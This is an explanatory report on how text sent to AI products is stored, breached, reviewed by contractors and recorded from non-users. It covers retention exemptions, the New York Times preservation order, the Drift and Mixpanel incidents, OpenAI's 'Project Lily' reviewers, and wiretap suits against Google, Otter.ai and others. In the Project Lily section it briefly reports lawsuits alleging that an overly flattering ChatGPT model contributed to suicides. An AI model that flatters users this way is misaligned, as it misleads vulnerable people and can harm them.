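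The table shows who holds the text under each arrangement as of late November 2026.

| Arrangement | Who stores the prompts and answers | What the provider's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for covered models | Anthropic, or Amazon or Google on their clouds | Approved reviewers can read the text, for example after a flag |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Nobody at Anthropic, with exceptions for law and misuse | No stored text in ordinary cases |
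| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | The business, in its own cloud account | No prompts or answers |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The business, for selected interactions | The category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI's encrypted logs, if it withdraws zero data retention | OpenAI | Nothing, unless the law requires review |

Anthropic's temporary exemption lets eligible businesses use Fable with zero data retention for "their own internal business applications". If a help-desk company qualifies, its engineers can use Fable to write code without Anthropic keeping their prompts, but the exemption doesn't automatically cover the tickets that the company's product summarises for other businesses. According to Anthropic, "certain products built on Claude" may offer the exemption to their own eligible business customers under terms agreed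 with Anthropic.

A help-desk vendor that says "we have zero data retention with Anthropic" could therefore be telling the truth but still mislead the shop that uses its software, if the agreement covers only the vendor's own staff. The shop should ask whether the agreement covers the product, and which models the product calls. Anthropic can also change or withdraw the exemption, so the answer may change.

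### The preservation order against OpenAI

OpenAI's problem in 2025 came from a lawsuit The New York Times had filed in late 2023 over the use of its articles to train models without permission, as Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* recounts. The Times wanted to search past answers from OpenAI's models for copied articles, but users or OpenAI's routine deletion could remove those answers first.

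On May 13, 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, Willison (2025) noted with alarm that the order covered supposedly temporary chats and paying customers' API outputs, which OpenAI normally kept for 30 days.

According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API traffic without a zero data retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu or ChatGPT Enterprise. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, clarified the Enterprise exclusion at a hearing on May 27. The order also did not affect API traffic under zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

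The order therefore covered every vendor's AI feature that called OpenAI's API on ordinary terms, though neither the vendors nor their customers were parties to the case. OpenAI published its explanation on June 5, more than three weeks after the order, so even a careful vendor might have kept promising 30-day deletion for most of that time without knowing the promise was false.

OpenAI opposed the order as an overreach that conflicted with its privacy commitments. It stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team. Asked whether the order violated the GDPR, OpenAI said only that it had to follow the law and that the demand did not meet its own privacy standards.

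The two sides agreed to end the duty, and the court filed their agreement on October 9. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) let OpenAI return to normal deletion for new data from September 26. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep saving new outputs for accounts linked to about 90 web domains, many of them little-known news sites, that the news organisations had listed.

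OpenAI described the remaining data as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The data probably starts in April, even though the order was made in May, because of the 30-day delay before deletion. A chat that a user deleted in mid-April would still have been on OpenAI's servers when the order arrived.

The exception for Europe may not cover everyone in Europe. When someone in Berlin uses ChatGPT, the request comes from Germany. But when they use an AI feature in a vendor's product, the vendor's server usually sends the request to OpenAI, and that server could be in Virginia. The agreement does not specify how OpenAI should determine where such requests come from. If OpenAI went by the server's location, the Berlin user's support ticket could still be in the preserved data.

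OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it would not hand over this data "at this time". In March 2026, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs predate a filter OpenAI introduced to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles. They may not be the ones it preserved under the 2025 order, but the ruling shows that a court can order a company to give stored answers to its opponent in a lawsuit.

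### What a vendor could truthfully have promised

Suppose a vendor used OpenAI's API, on ordinary terms and from a server in the United States, to summarise a support ticket on May 1, 2025. OpenAI would normally have deleted the prompt and the summary by May 31. Because of the court order, in October it still had to keep the summary, with no end date. If the vendor had told its customers "our AI provider deletes your data within 30 days", that promise turned out to be false, even though the vendor had done nothing wrong after making it.

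OpenAI's policy had an exception for data it was "legally required to retain". If the vendor had repeated that exception, its promise would have stayed true but been less reassuring, which is probably why vendors' marketing tends to leave out exceptions that are in the provider's contract. A vendor with zero data retention could have made a stronger promise that stayed true despite the order.

In 2026, the same kind of agreement didn't guarantee access to Anthropic's new models on the same terms. A vendor could say in May that Anthropic stored none of its customers' text, but could not promise this for future models.

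The vendor controlled which model its product used, so it could have promised to notify customers before switching to any model whose provider stored their text. It could have kept that promise despite Anthropic's rule. A similar promise about court orders would have been harder to keep, because the order against OpenAI applied to data already on its servers and took effect before most people had heard of it.

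### Weighing misuse detection against confidentiality

Anthropic's safety argument seems sound as far as it goes. A powerful model can help an attacker seriously harm people who have never heard of the vendor or the model provider, and their interests matter too. Retention can also protect the business itself. Anthropic reports that some misuse involved credentials stolen from its enterprise customers, and a bank would presumably want to know if a thief was running attacks through its account.

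It is harder to judge how much the stored text adds, because Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for attacks the company caught only because it had kept the data. The exemptions also cast doubt on whether 30 days of retention is essential, since large companies could go without it from September. Anthropic could answer that it knows these companies, that its real-time filters still check every request, and that the risk is acceptable for a few months. But attackers can still steal a known company's credentials.

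The case against retention holds even if Anthropic is trustworthy. Stored text can leak, and the order against OpenAI shows that a court can require a provider to keep 30-day logs indefinitely. A similar order against Anthropic could cover prompts sent to Fable under the default rule, but Anthropic couldn't preserve text it had never kept.

Moving the data to the business's own storage is a good compromise for a company that uses the model internally. A court could still order the company to preserve its records, but the company would at least know about the order and could object. However, Anthropic sends its flags to the business, which helps little if the business is the one misusing the model. OpenAI's system seems somewhat better here, because OpenAI also learns the type and severity of the alert and can act on it.

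The compromise is less attractive for people whose data reaches the model through a vendor. When a bank investigates an alert, its own staff read its own records, but a help-desk vendor's staff may read messages that people sent to a shop. Those people are no more likely to have heard of the vendor than of Anthropic.

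## Contractors, analytics firms and chat integrations: exposure elsewhere in the chain

People's data can also reach strangers through companies that neither sell the software nor run the model. In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft, which owns the AI chat tool Drift, and used them to copy records from hundreds of other companies. In November 2025, a breach at the analytics firm Mixpanel exposed details of people with OpenAI accounts. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying contractors to read ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI did to improve its models.

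### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions and pass likely buyers to the sales team. To do this, it looks up and saves records in the company's Salesforce account. An administrator approves the connection once, and Drift then holds an access token, a string of characters that lets one program access another without a password. Programs can usually renew these tokens automatically, so the access may last until someone revokes it.

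A prompt contains only the text for one request, but anyone who holds an access token can fetch any record it covers, even when nobody is using the chat. Suppose a company's chat assistant looks up 50 old support tickets a day, using a token that covers all 200,000 of them. Someone who stole a day's prompts would get at most 50 tickets, while someone who stole the token could copy all 200,000.

The attackers got into Salesloft's systems and took the tokens that Drift held for its customers. Google's threat researchers, who published a warning on August 26, said the attackers used the tokens from August 8 to at least August 18 to export large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts, which they searched for passwords and keys to other services. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. Because the tokens were genuine, the attackers did not need users' passwords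 or login codes from their phones.

Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company, was one of the victims and published a detailed account on September 2. The attackers took the text of support cases it handled in Salesforce, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments. Customers sometimes paste logs or passwords into support requests, so Cloudflare told them to treat anything they had shared this way as compromised. It also found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text and replaced them. A person who had only emailed the support desk could have been affected without opening a chat window.

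News of the breach took time to reach the people affected. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on August 20 and told Cloudflare on August 23. Cloudflare had notified its affected customers by September 2. Salesloft at first said the incident affected only companies that had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google reported that the attackers had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as compromised.

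The administrators who connected Drift had approved its access, but the people who wrote the support tickets had no similar notice. A notice probably wouldn't have helped them, since "we use a chat tool on our website" doesn't suggest that the tool can open old tickets.

AI had little to do with the theft, because attackers can steal tokens from any connected program. But an AI assistant is more useful when it can read more, which gives companies a reason to grant it broad access. If a company drops an assistant after a month's trial and removes the chat window without revoking the token, the access may continue.

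### Mixpanel, November 2025

Many companies use an analytics firm to learn how people use their websites. OpenAI used Mixpanel for this on platform.openai.com, where developers manage their API accounts. Analytics tools typically run a script in the web page that sends the firm details from the visitor's browser.

An attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel's systems, and Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9, according to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The dataset may have included account holders' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. It did not include chats, prompts, answers, API usage data, passwords, API keys, payment details or government IDs.

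The people exposed were mostly those who log in to OpenAI's developer site, such as engineers at software vendors. A support worker whose software sends tickets to OpenAI never logs in there, so that use alone would not have put her in this dataset.

The stolen details could still help an attacker reach users' data indirectly. The attacker might email an engineer at a help-desk vendor, quote her correct organisation ID and ask her to log in again. If she did so on a fake website, the attacker might get into the vendor's OpenAI account and see any files or answers stored there. OpenAI warned account holders about this kind of phishing and recommended multi-factor authentication. It found no evidence that the breach had affected anything outside Mixpanel's systems.

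Mixpanel gave OpenAI the dataset on November 25, 16 days after discovering the attack. The next day, OpenAI published its notice, started emailing the people and organisations affected, and stopped using Mixpanel. The first version of the notice mentioned only API users. On December 19, OpenAI added that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else. But a ChatGPT user who checked the email in early December against the public notice, which did not yet mention ChatGPT users, might have taken it for a scam.

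The subprocessor list that OpenAI (2025) put into effect on April 30, about six months before the breach, did not include Mixpanel. The omission was probably deliberate, because the list covers companies that process "Customer Data", which OpenAI (2025) defines in its current data processing agreement as personal data it processes on a customer's behalf. OpenAI was studying how people used its own website, so it presumably treated the analytics data as its own.

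The same definition limits what OpenAI must report under the contract. OpenAI promises to tell customers "without undue delay" about a breach of Customer Data. That promise might not cover a theft of analytics data, although data protection law could still require a notice.

### The contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

On September 14, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. The report draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts. OpenAI wants to use the ratings to improve ChatGPT's replies, for instance by making them less flattering.

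Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), citing 404 Media, reports that reviewers check whether ChatGPT answered the question and look for condescending language, emojis and phrasing typical of AI. They also mark down replies in which ChatGPT pretends to have a human life, such as "as a chef, I like to...". They flag obvious factual mistakes but don't otherwise grade accuracy. The project is separate from the teams that look for threats of violence or self-harm, so it is not the safety review that model providers give as a reason for retaining prompts.

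The reviewers can see whole conversations but not usernames. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they can also see, above the prompt, a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. Before reviewers see the text, OpenAI runs it through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes, misses uncommon identifiers and can remove too little when context is limited.

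The memory summary makes de-identification harder. Suppose a user asks how to respond to an unfair complaint from a parent, and the summary records that she teaches chemistry in a small Norwegian town, is training for a triathlon and is getting divorced. Neither the conversation nor the summary contains her name, but a colleague who saw both would probably recognise her. A contractor reviewing the conversation is unlikely to know her, but still learns things from the summary that she did not mention in that conversation.

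Many users would object to a stranger reading their chats. In a survey of 300 ChatGPT users in the United States by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents were more concerned about them than about email or social media posts. Nearly half had discussed health topics with a chatbot, and more than a third had discussed their finances. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their conversations.

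There is a reasonable case for the work, because people are well placed to notice when a reply is condescending or merely tells users what they want to hear, and several lawsuits allege that an overly flattering ChatGPT model contributed to suicides. But OpenAI could do it with conversations from people who had agreed to this use.

### What OpenAI tells users

OpenAI discloses that people may read chats, but it does so on a help page about consumer data, where most users wouldn't look. It says authorised staff and "trusted service providers" may access content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or security incidents, to provide support, to handle legal matters, and to improve models unless the user has opted out.

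A user who wanted to know what the training setting does would more likely have read OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026). It explains that OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations, and takes steps to reduce personal information in the training data. It doesn't mention human readers, so most people would picture only a computer processing the text.

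The help page also makes the practice sound smaller than Cox's report does. OpenAI says that "a limited number" of people have access and that it may send "select portions" of content to outside companies for annotation, while Cox describes hundreds of contractors who can see entire conversations. Both descriptions could be accurate, because ChatGPT has more than 900 million users and even a million conversations would be a tiny share of the total.

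404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. Constantin reported that OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page.

On its public pages, OpenAI explains which conversations are eligible for model improvement but not how it chooses which ones to review. Chats from personal accounts are eligible by default. Users can opt out, and OpenAI does not use temporary chats to improve its models unless the user saves them.

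Opting out may do little to protect earlier conversations. Suppose someone discusses a diagnosis with ChatGPT on October 1 and opts out on October 10. OpenAI promises not to train on conversations that begin after the opt-out, but doesn't say whether it withdraws earlier ones from review. If the person deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the company has already de-identified it and separated it from the account. A chat that OpenAI has prepared for reviewers could fall under that exception.

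### The class action and other companies' practices

Soon after the report, apparently on September 16, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent. No court has established these claims, and the figure of millions comes from the plaintiffs.

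OpenAI might respond as it did in an earlier, separate case. In July, it argued that a ChatGPT user had consented to the alleged disclosure of her prompts by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). That argument would be more persuasive for Project Lily if OpenAI had mentioned human readers next to the training setting. In Europe, OpenAI also couldn't rely on the contractors being unable to identify anyone. As Constantin notes, the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, regardless of whether the recipient could identify them.

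Other AI companies use human reviewers too. Anthropic confirmed that it does so for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and said it removes account identifiers first. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits what personal information its contractors see, but that those working on AI personalisation may see some. Google displays a notice in Gemini that people review some saved chats. OpenAI could easily improve its own disclosure by adding a similar notice, which users could read without searching the help pages.

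### Whether business and API data is included

The reports about Project Lily concern ChatGPT conversations. AI features in other companies' software normally send data to OpenAI through its API. By default, OpenAI doesn't use API data to improve its models, nor data from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare accounts. A support ticket summarised by one of these features should therefore stay out of Project Lily, unless the vendor has chosen to share its data with OpenAI. Outsiders can't confirm this, but there is no evidence that business or API data has reached the project's reviewers.

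The protection depends on which account the text is sent through, not on its content. If a support worker pastes the same ticket into her personal ChatGPT account to summarize it, OpenAI's consumer terms apply. A contractor could then read the ticket, and her employer's contracts with the vendor would not prevent it.

Contractors can also read some API content to check it for policy violations. OpenAI's (2026) June subprocessor list includes two outsourcing companies, TaskUs and Accenture, for content moderation on the API and ChatGPT Business. If OpenAI's models flag content as violating its policies, OpenAI may share samples with these contractors for review. TaskUs does this work in the Philippines, and Accenture's listed locations are the United States, Canada and the Philippines. Suppose a shopper threatens in a support ticket to burn down a warehouse, and the help desk's AI feature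 sends the ticket to OpenAI for a summary. If OpenAI's models flagged the ticket, a moderator in the Philippines could read it.

This review is much narrower than Project Lily, because it covers only flagged samples and the moderation platform keeps them only during the review. It has grown, though. The April 2025 list shows only one of the two outsourcing companies, TaskUs, moderating API content, while Accenture provided only customer support.

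### Which of these companies a customer could find

As the table shows, a subprocessor list would normally leave out several of the companies in these cases, because they were not handling data on a customer's behalf. The Salesloft entry is an estimate because each affected company kept its own list.

| Company | What it could receive | On a subprocessor list? |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, as a support system | Support tickets | Yes, OpenAI lists it for customer support |
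| Salesloft, through Drift | Any records its token covered | Probably not, if a company used it only for its own sales |
| Mixpanel | Details of people logged in to OpenAI's developer site | Not on OpenAI's April 2025 list |
| Outside firms reviewing ChatGPT chats | Conversations from personal accounts | Not for this work, because OpenAI's list covers only business products and the API |
| TaskUs and Accenture | Flagged samples of API content | Yes, on OpenAI's list |

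A subprocessor can be correctly listed and still be hard to find. A shop that uses a help-desk product would normally read the vendor's list, which might name OpenAI. To learn about TaskUs, it would have to read OpenAI's list as well. OpenAI gives its customers 30 days to object to a new subprocessor, and if they can't resolve the objection, either side can end the contract. But OpenAI's customer is the help-desk vendor, so the shop can only ask the vendor to object.

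Drift is even harder to find, because a list that includes Salesforce doesn't show which other programs can access the Salesforce account. The shop would have to ask its vendor which outside programs hold tokens for the systems that store its tickets, and what each token lets them read.

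## AI notetakers and call assistants: people who never agreed to the terms

A shop can ask its help-desk vendor which companies handle its tickets, but someone who phones the shop usually has no contract with the vendor. If the shop adds another company's AI to its phone line, that company can transcribe and analyse everything the caller says. The same can happen in a video meeting when one participant turns on an AI notetaker.

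Some of these non-users have sued in the United States, often under a California wiretapping law. In the two leading cases, against Google and the transcription company Otter.ai, judges have let central claims proceed. The judges decided only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation, and neither has found that the company broke the law.

### How the AI gets into the conversation

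Google's call-centre product, Cloud Contact Center AI, has a "virtual agent" that can talk to callers directly. When a human employee takes over, the caller hears only the employee, but the software can transcribe the call and suggest replies, according to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), a law firm's account of the case.

A meeting's host turns on the notetaker, and it starts working once people join. The law firm MoFo notes that participants may see a notice, though its form and timing vary, and that some products let only the host or subscriber change the settings. Some notetakers join as a visible participant, while others pick up the sound from one person's computer and don't appear in the attendee list. Corporate lawyers have begun removing notetakers before meetings start, according to PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited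 Is Now Exhibit A* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

### What the California law requires

Most of the California plaintiffs rely on Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA). In the form that matters here, a claim has three parts:

1. A company read a communication, or tried to learn its contents, while it was in transit.
2. The company did not have the consent of everyone in the conversation.
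3. The company was a third party, and not just a tool of someone in the conversation.

An AI that suggests replies during a call has to process the caller's words as they are spoken, so it is hard to argue that the words were not in transit. Software that transcribes a saved recording the next day might fall outside Section 631. But Section 632 prohibits recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and Section 632.7 covers certain mobile and cordless calls even if they are not confidential.

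Courts disagree most about who counts as a third party. A business that listens to its own caller is not eavesdropping, and if it uses a tape recorder, the recorder's manufacturer hears nothing. A cloud AI service resembles the tape recorder because the business chose it and uses it for its own calls. But the conversation also passes through the vendor's computers, where the vendor may be able to keep it and learn from it.

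Courts have used two tests to decide whether a vendor is merely an extension of the business it serves, as ZwillGen explains. Under the extension test, plaintiffs must allege that the vendor used the conversation for its own purposes. A court took this approach in *Graham v. Noom* (2021), where the software company FullStory got no independent benefit from the data it collected for the weight-loss company Noom. Under the capability test, which a court applied in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), plaintiffs need only allege that the vendor could use the data for its own purposes, even if it never does.

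### Ambriz v. Google

Misael Ambriz sued Google in October 2023, alleging that it had listened to and transcribed his calls to Verizon without his knowledge or consent. He argued in the complaint, quoted in Law360's *Google AI Accused Of Wiretapping Customer Service Calls* (2023), that Google's product "is not like a tape recorder". Google called its software "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*.

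Judge Rita Lin ruled against Ambriz in June 2024 because CIPA exempts telephone companies and their agents, and she found that Google had acted as Verizon's agent, according to *Google’s Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*. She let him try again. Other plaintiffs joined him, and the case grew to include calls to businesses such as Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot.

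Google asked Lin to dismiss the new version because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the company used the calls for its own purposes. She refused on February 10, 2025. One clause of Section 631 already deals with using intercepted information, so she saw no reason to read a use requirement into the others and applied the capability test.

As evidence of capability, Lin cited Google's terms of service, which let Google use call data for its own purposes if the business gives permission. She wrote that it would be "illogical" for Google to give itself a right "to do something it is not capable of doing" (quoted in MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*). Lin also rejected Google's argument that it did not train its AI on the data, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). Under the capability test, a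 vendor that keeps its promise not to train on the data can still count as a third party.

The plaintiffs have since amended their complaint, and Google has shifted its defence towards consent. In June 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the third amended complaint, arguing that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon had told callers that they use outside providers to record and assist with calls. Google said it "strictly requires" its customers to make these disclosures (MLex, *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied in August that Google needed to obtain consent itself and could not rely on other companies' policies for it (MLex, *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say*, 2026). On September 10, Google responded that the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions" (MLex, *Google files reply in support of dismissing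 US wiretap case*, 2026). The motion was still undecided at the time of that filing, the latest reported step in the case.

### The Otter.ai litigation

Otter.ai sells a notetaker for Zoom, Google Meet and Microsoft Teams. Justin Brewer, a California resident, sued the company in August 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Otter.ai Sued Under Wiretap Laws Over Meeting Transcription Tool* (2025). In what is now a consolidated class action, the plaintiffs allege that Otter records and transcribes private conversations without consent from all participants and uses the recordings to train AI models without adequate disclosure.

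Otter argued that it only provides a service at the direction of the account holder or host, and that the plaintiffs had suffered no concrete injury. At a hearing in early August 2026, Judge Eumi Lee said she was "not persuaded" by the injury argument (Miller, *Otter.ai faces skeptical US judge in bid to dismiss privacy litigation*, 2026). Within days, she let the plaintiffs pursue their claims under CIPA and the federal wiretap law, and under an Illinois law on biometric data, in this case voice data (MLex, *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed*, 2026).

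Lee dismissed the claims that Otter had accessed computers without authorisation, along with several narrower privacy claims, but let the plaintiffs amend them. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that she also found several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy. Such an expectation is presumably easier to allege for a medical appointment than for a sales webinar with 200 attendees.

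The host defence failed at this stage because Otter allegedly used the recordings for its own purposes. Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains that Lee found it plausible that Otter had kept conversations and used them commercially, including to develop machine-learning models. An allegation of actual use satisfies either test, so the plaintiffs have a less controversial argument here than in Ambriz. But they will eventually have to prove that use. If the evidence showed that Otter had not used their conversations, they would need to rely on the capability test.

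### How a training clause can decide the case

Suppose four vendors offer a call centre the same live transcription, and no caller has consented. The vendors differ only in what they may do with the words. The table shows whether each would probably count as a third party to the call.

| Vendor's arrangement | Extension test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models on the calls | Third party | Third party |
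| May train if the business agrees, but hasn't | Tool of the business | Third party, by Lin's reasoning |
| Contract forbids any use of its own, but readable transcripts sit on its servers | Tool of the business | Uncertain |
| Software runs on the business's computers and the vendor receives nothing | Tool of the business | Tool of the business |

It is uncertain whether a contractual ban on using the data protects a vendor, and most vendors would care about the answer. A ban gives a vendor a good argument, because Lin inferred Google's capability from a clause that permitted use. But she described it as a "technological capability", and a ban doesn't remove the technology. A vendor that cannot receive the audio at all is much safer. Zero data retention may help too, but the vendor still has the words on its computers during the call, even if it deletes the transcript afterwards.

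Lin's reasoning might also apply to model providers further along the chain. OpenAI's opt-in for training on API data is quite similar to the permission clause in Google's terms. If a notetaker sent live speech to OpenAI, a plaintiff could argue that the opt-in shows capability. None of the rulings described here extends the reasoning to such providers.

Plaintiffs' lawyers look for such clauses. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, filed in July 2026, a woman alleges that she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and that SoundHound's voice agent answered, took her name and card details, and kept the information to improve its AI. According to *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026), she quotes SoundHound's privacy policy to argue that the company acts for itself and not just for the restaurant. Publishing that policy did not obviously give her any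 notice.

The best precedent for a supplier that uses speech only to run its service comes from federal law. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a plaintiff alleged that the phone provider RingCentral had used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics. An Illinois federal court dismissed the claim in January 2026 (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*). The federal wiretap law exempts interceptions that a communications provider makes in the ordinary course of its business, and the court considered the AI analysis essential to RingCentral's core service. It distinguished cases in which companies had used intercepted content for targeted advertising. The plaintiff brought no state claim, so the ruling doesn't settle whether such a supplier would be liable under CIPA.

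### The case against the capability test

Almost any cloud service that handles readable speech could use it for something else. A company that stores voicemail or provides live captions for deaf callers could train a model on the words, even if it has never considered doing so. Under a literal reading of the capability test, these companies would be third parties, and their business customers would need every speaker's consent to use fairly ordinary software. This is a strong objection to the test, particularly when a vendor has promised by contract not to use the data.

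The best argument for the test is that callers can't see what happens on a vendor's servers. If they could sue only when they knew the vendor had used their calls, many true claims would fail because only the vendor has the evidence. This is a good reason to let a case begin, but a much weaker reason to hold a vendor liable once its records have shown that it never used the calls.

Judges have nevertheless continued to apply the test. A court used it in 2025 against ConverseNow, whose AI allegedly took a woman's pizza order while she believed she was talking to a Domino's employee (Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025)). In November 2025 another court adopted it in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyses customer-service calls. That court also found the plaintiff had adequately alleged actual use, so the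 test may not have changed the result.

In federal court, defendants can also argue that the plaintiff has not shown a concrete injury, as federal courts require. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* argues that the mere ability to misuse data no longer counts as such an injury after *Popa*, a ruling about the routine tracking of website visitors. Google won on similar grounds in July 2026 in *Thele v. Google*, where the plaintiffs complained that it had turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default. The plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini accessed, and they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint.

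The argument works less well for recorded conversations. In both Otter and Lisota, the judges accepted that secret listening could itself be an injury. A caller also can't turn off a call centre's AI the way a Gmail user can turn off Gemini. Plaintiffs may avoid the problem by suing in state court, where the rules on injury can be looser. Bleicher and Landis suspect this is why Thompson made only state-law claims against SoundHound.

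### Three ways of asking non-users

The simplest way to ask for consent is an announcement, such as "this call will be recorded". Thompson says the one she heard didn't tell her that an outside AI company would receive her words and use them for its own purposes. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that she also alleges SoundHound received the call before any greeting played. Google's required disclosures are better if they work as Google describes, because they mention outside providers. A business could also name the vendor and disclose any AI training in one sentence. Even then, callers may only be able to refuse by hanging up, which is hard for someone reporting a stolen bank card. People who join a meeting late miss the announcement.

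A vendor can instead rely on the host to tell everyone. But hosts sometimes forget, and they may not know about the vendor's training settings. In *Chamberlain v. Granola*, also filed in July 2026, a Florida woman who had never used Granola alleges that another participant's copy of the app recorded her. She quotes Granola's website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." Granola offers video watermarks and notices in the meeting chat, but she alleges that the user has to turn them on.

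According to her complaint, Granola also uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans. Only the account holder can opt out, not the other participants. Federal law normally requires only one party to consent to a recording, so the account holder's consent would be enough. The law makes an exception for interceptions meant to further a separate crime or civil wrong, and the plaintiff argues that Granola's alleged violations of California law trigger it.

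A host's assurance can also be false. In two California lawsuits over software that records medical appointments, patients allege that the AI-generated notes contained false statements that they had been told about the recording and had agreed to it.

Asking each person is the most reliable method, and Saladrigas and colleagues advise businesses to obtain and document express consent from all participants before any AI processing begins. But if one person in a meeting of eight refuses, the notetaker has to be turned off for everybody. People may also feel unable to refuse. A job applicant is unlikely to object to the interviewer's software, and a patient may not want to annoy the doctor.

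Agreeing to AI notes is different from agreeing to let a model be trained on them, so the vendor or host would need to ask about each separately. Even if everyone in a meeting agrees to both, they may discuss the sick leave of a colleague who isn't there and hasn't been asked.

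## How many vendors leave model providers off their lists: the DataGrail survey

To tell callers which AI companies receive their words, a business normally relies on its vendor's list of subprocessors. In May 2026, DataGrail, which sells privacy management software, reported that 63.6% of vendors advertising AI did not disclose an outside AI company in their legal documents. DataGrail inferred this by comparing documents, and the figure could include vendors whose arrangements are proper.

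### How a customer is supposed to find out

A typical subprocessor list, such as OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* (2026), gives each company's name, the products it works on, where it processes data and why. When a vendor wants to add a company, it posts a notice. Optimizely, a marketing-software company, announced on July 14 in its *2026 customer notices* (2026) that it would add Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure to the list for its AI product, Opal, on August 13. Customers who follow the page get an email about such notices. The announcement described both companies only as "Cloud Service Providers". Amazon and Microsoft can store files or run AI models, so a customer would have to ask which they would do for Opal.

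The customer can then object. Under OpenAI's current data processing agreement, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a help-desk vendor notified of a new subprocessor on December 1, 2026 would have until December 31 to object. If it objected on the last day, the two companies would have 30 days, until January 30, 2027, to settle the matter. OpenAI must work with the vendor and offer "commercially reasonable alternatives". If OpenAI reasonably judges that none is feasible, or the 30 days run out, either side can end the services that depend on the new subprocessor, and OpenAI refunds any prepaid fees for the remaining period.

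So a vendor that objects may lose the service, which is a serious deterrent if its product depends on OpenAI's models. OpenAI also doesn't promise in this clause to wait until the objection period ends before using the new company. For UK data, the agreement adds standard clauses that require advance notice. But OpenAI sets the length of that notice by referring back to the same clause, which only gives periods for objecting and for resolving the objection.

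OpenAI can announce changes to its subprocessor list in a blog post, and it emails only customers who have subscribed to updates. This may not be enough in Europe. A processor can't change its agreement with a customer merely by publishing the change on its website, according to *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, the law firm Elvinger Hoss' summary of guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under the same guidance, the agreement should include the list of subprocessors, so a change to the list arguably needs direct notice too. The EDPB wrote in a later opinion that processors should proactively supply the names of their subprocessors and keep them up to date.

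Clario, a small vendor, promises in its *Sub-Processor List* (2026) to email registered users at least 30 days before a new subprocessor starts work, which is better notice than a blog post. If Clario can't resolve a customer's objection, the customer can leave with a full export of its data.

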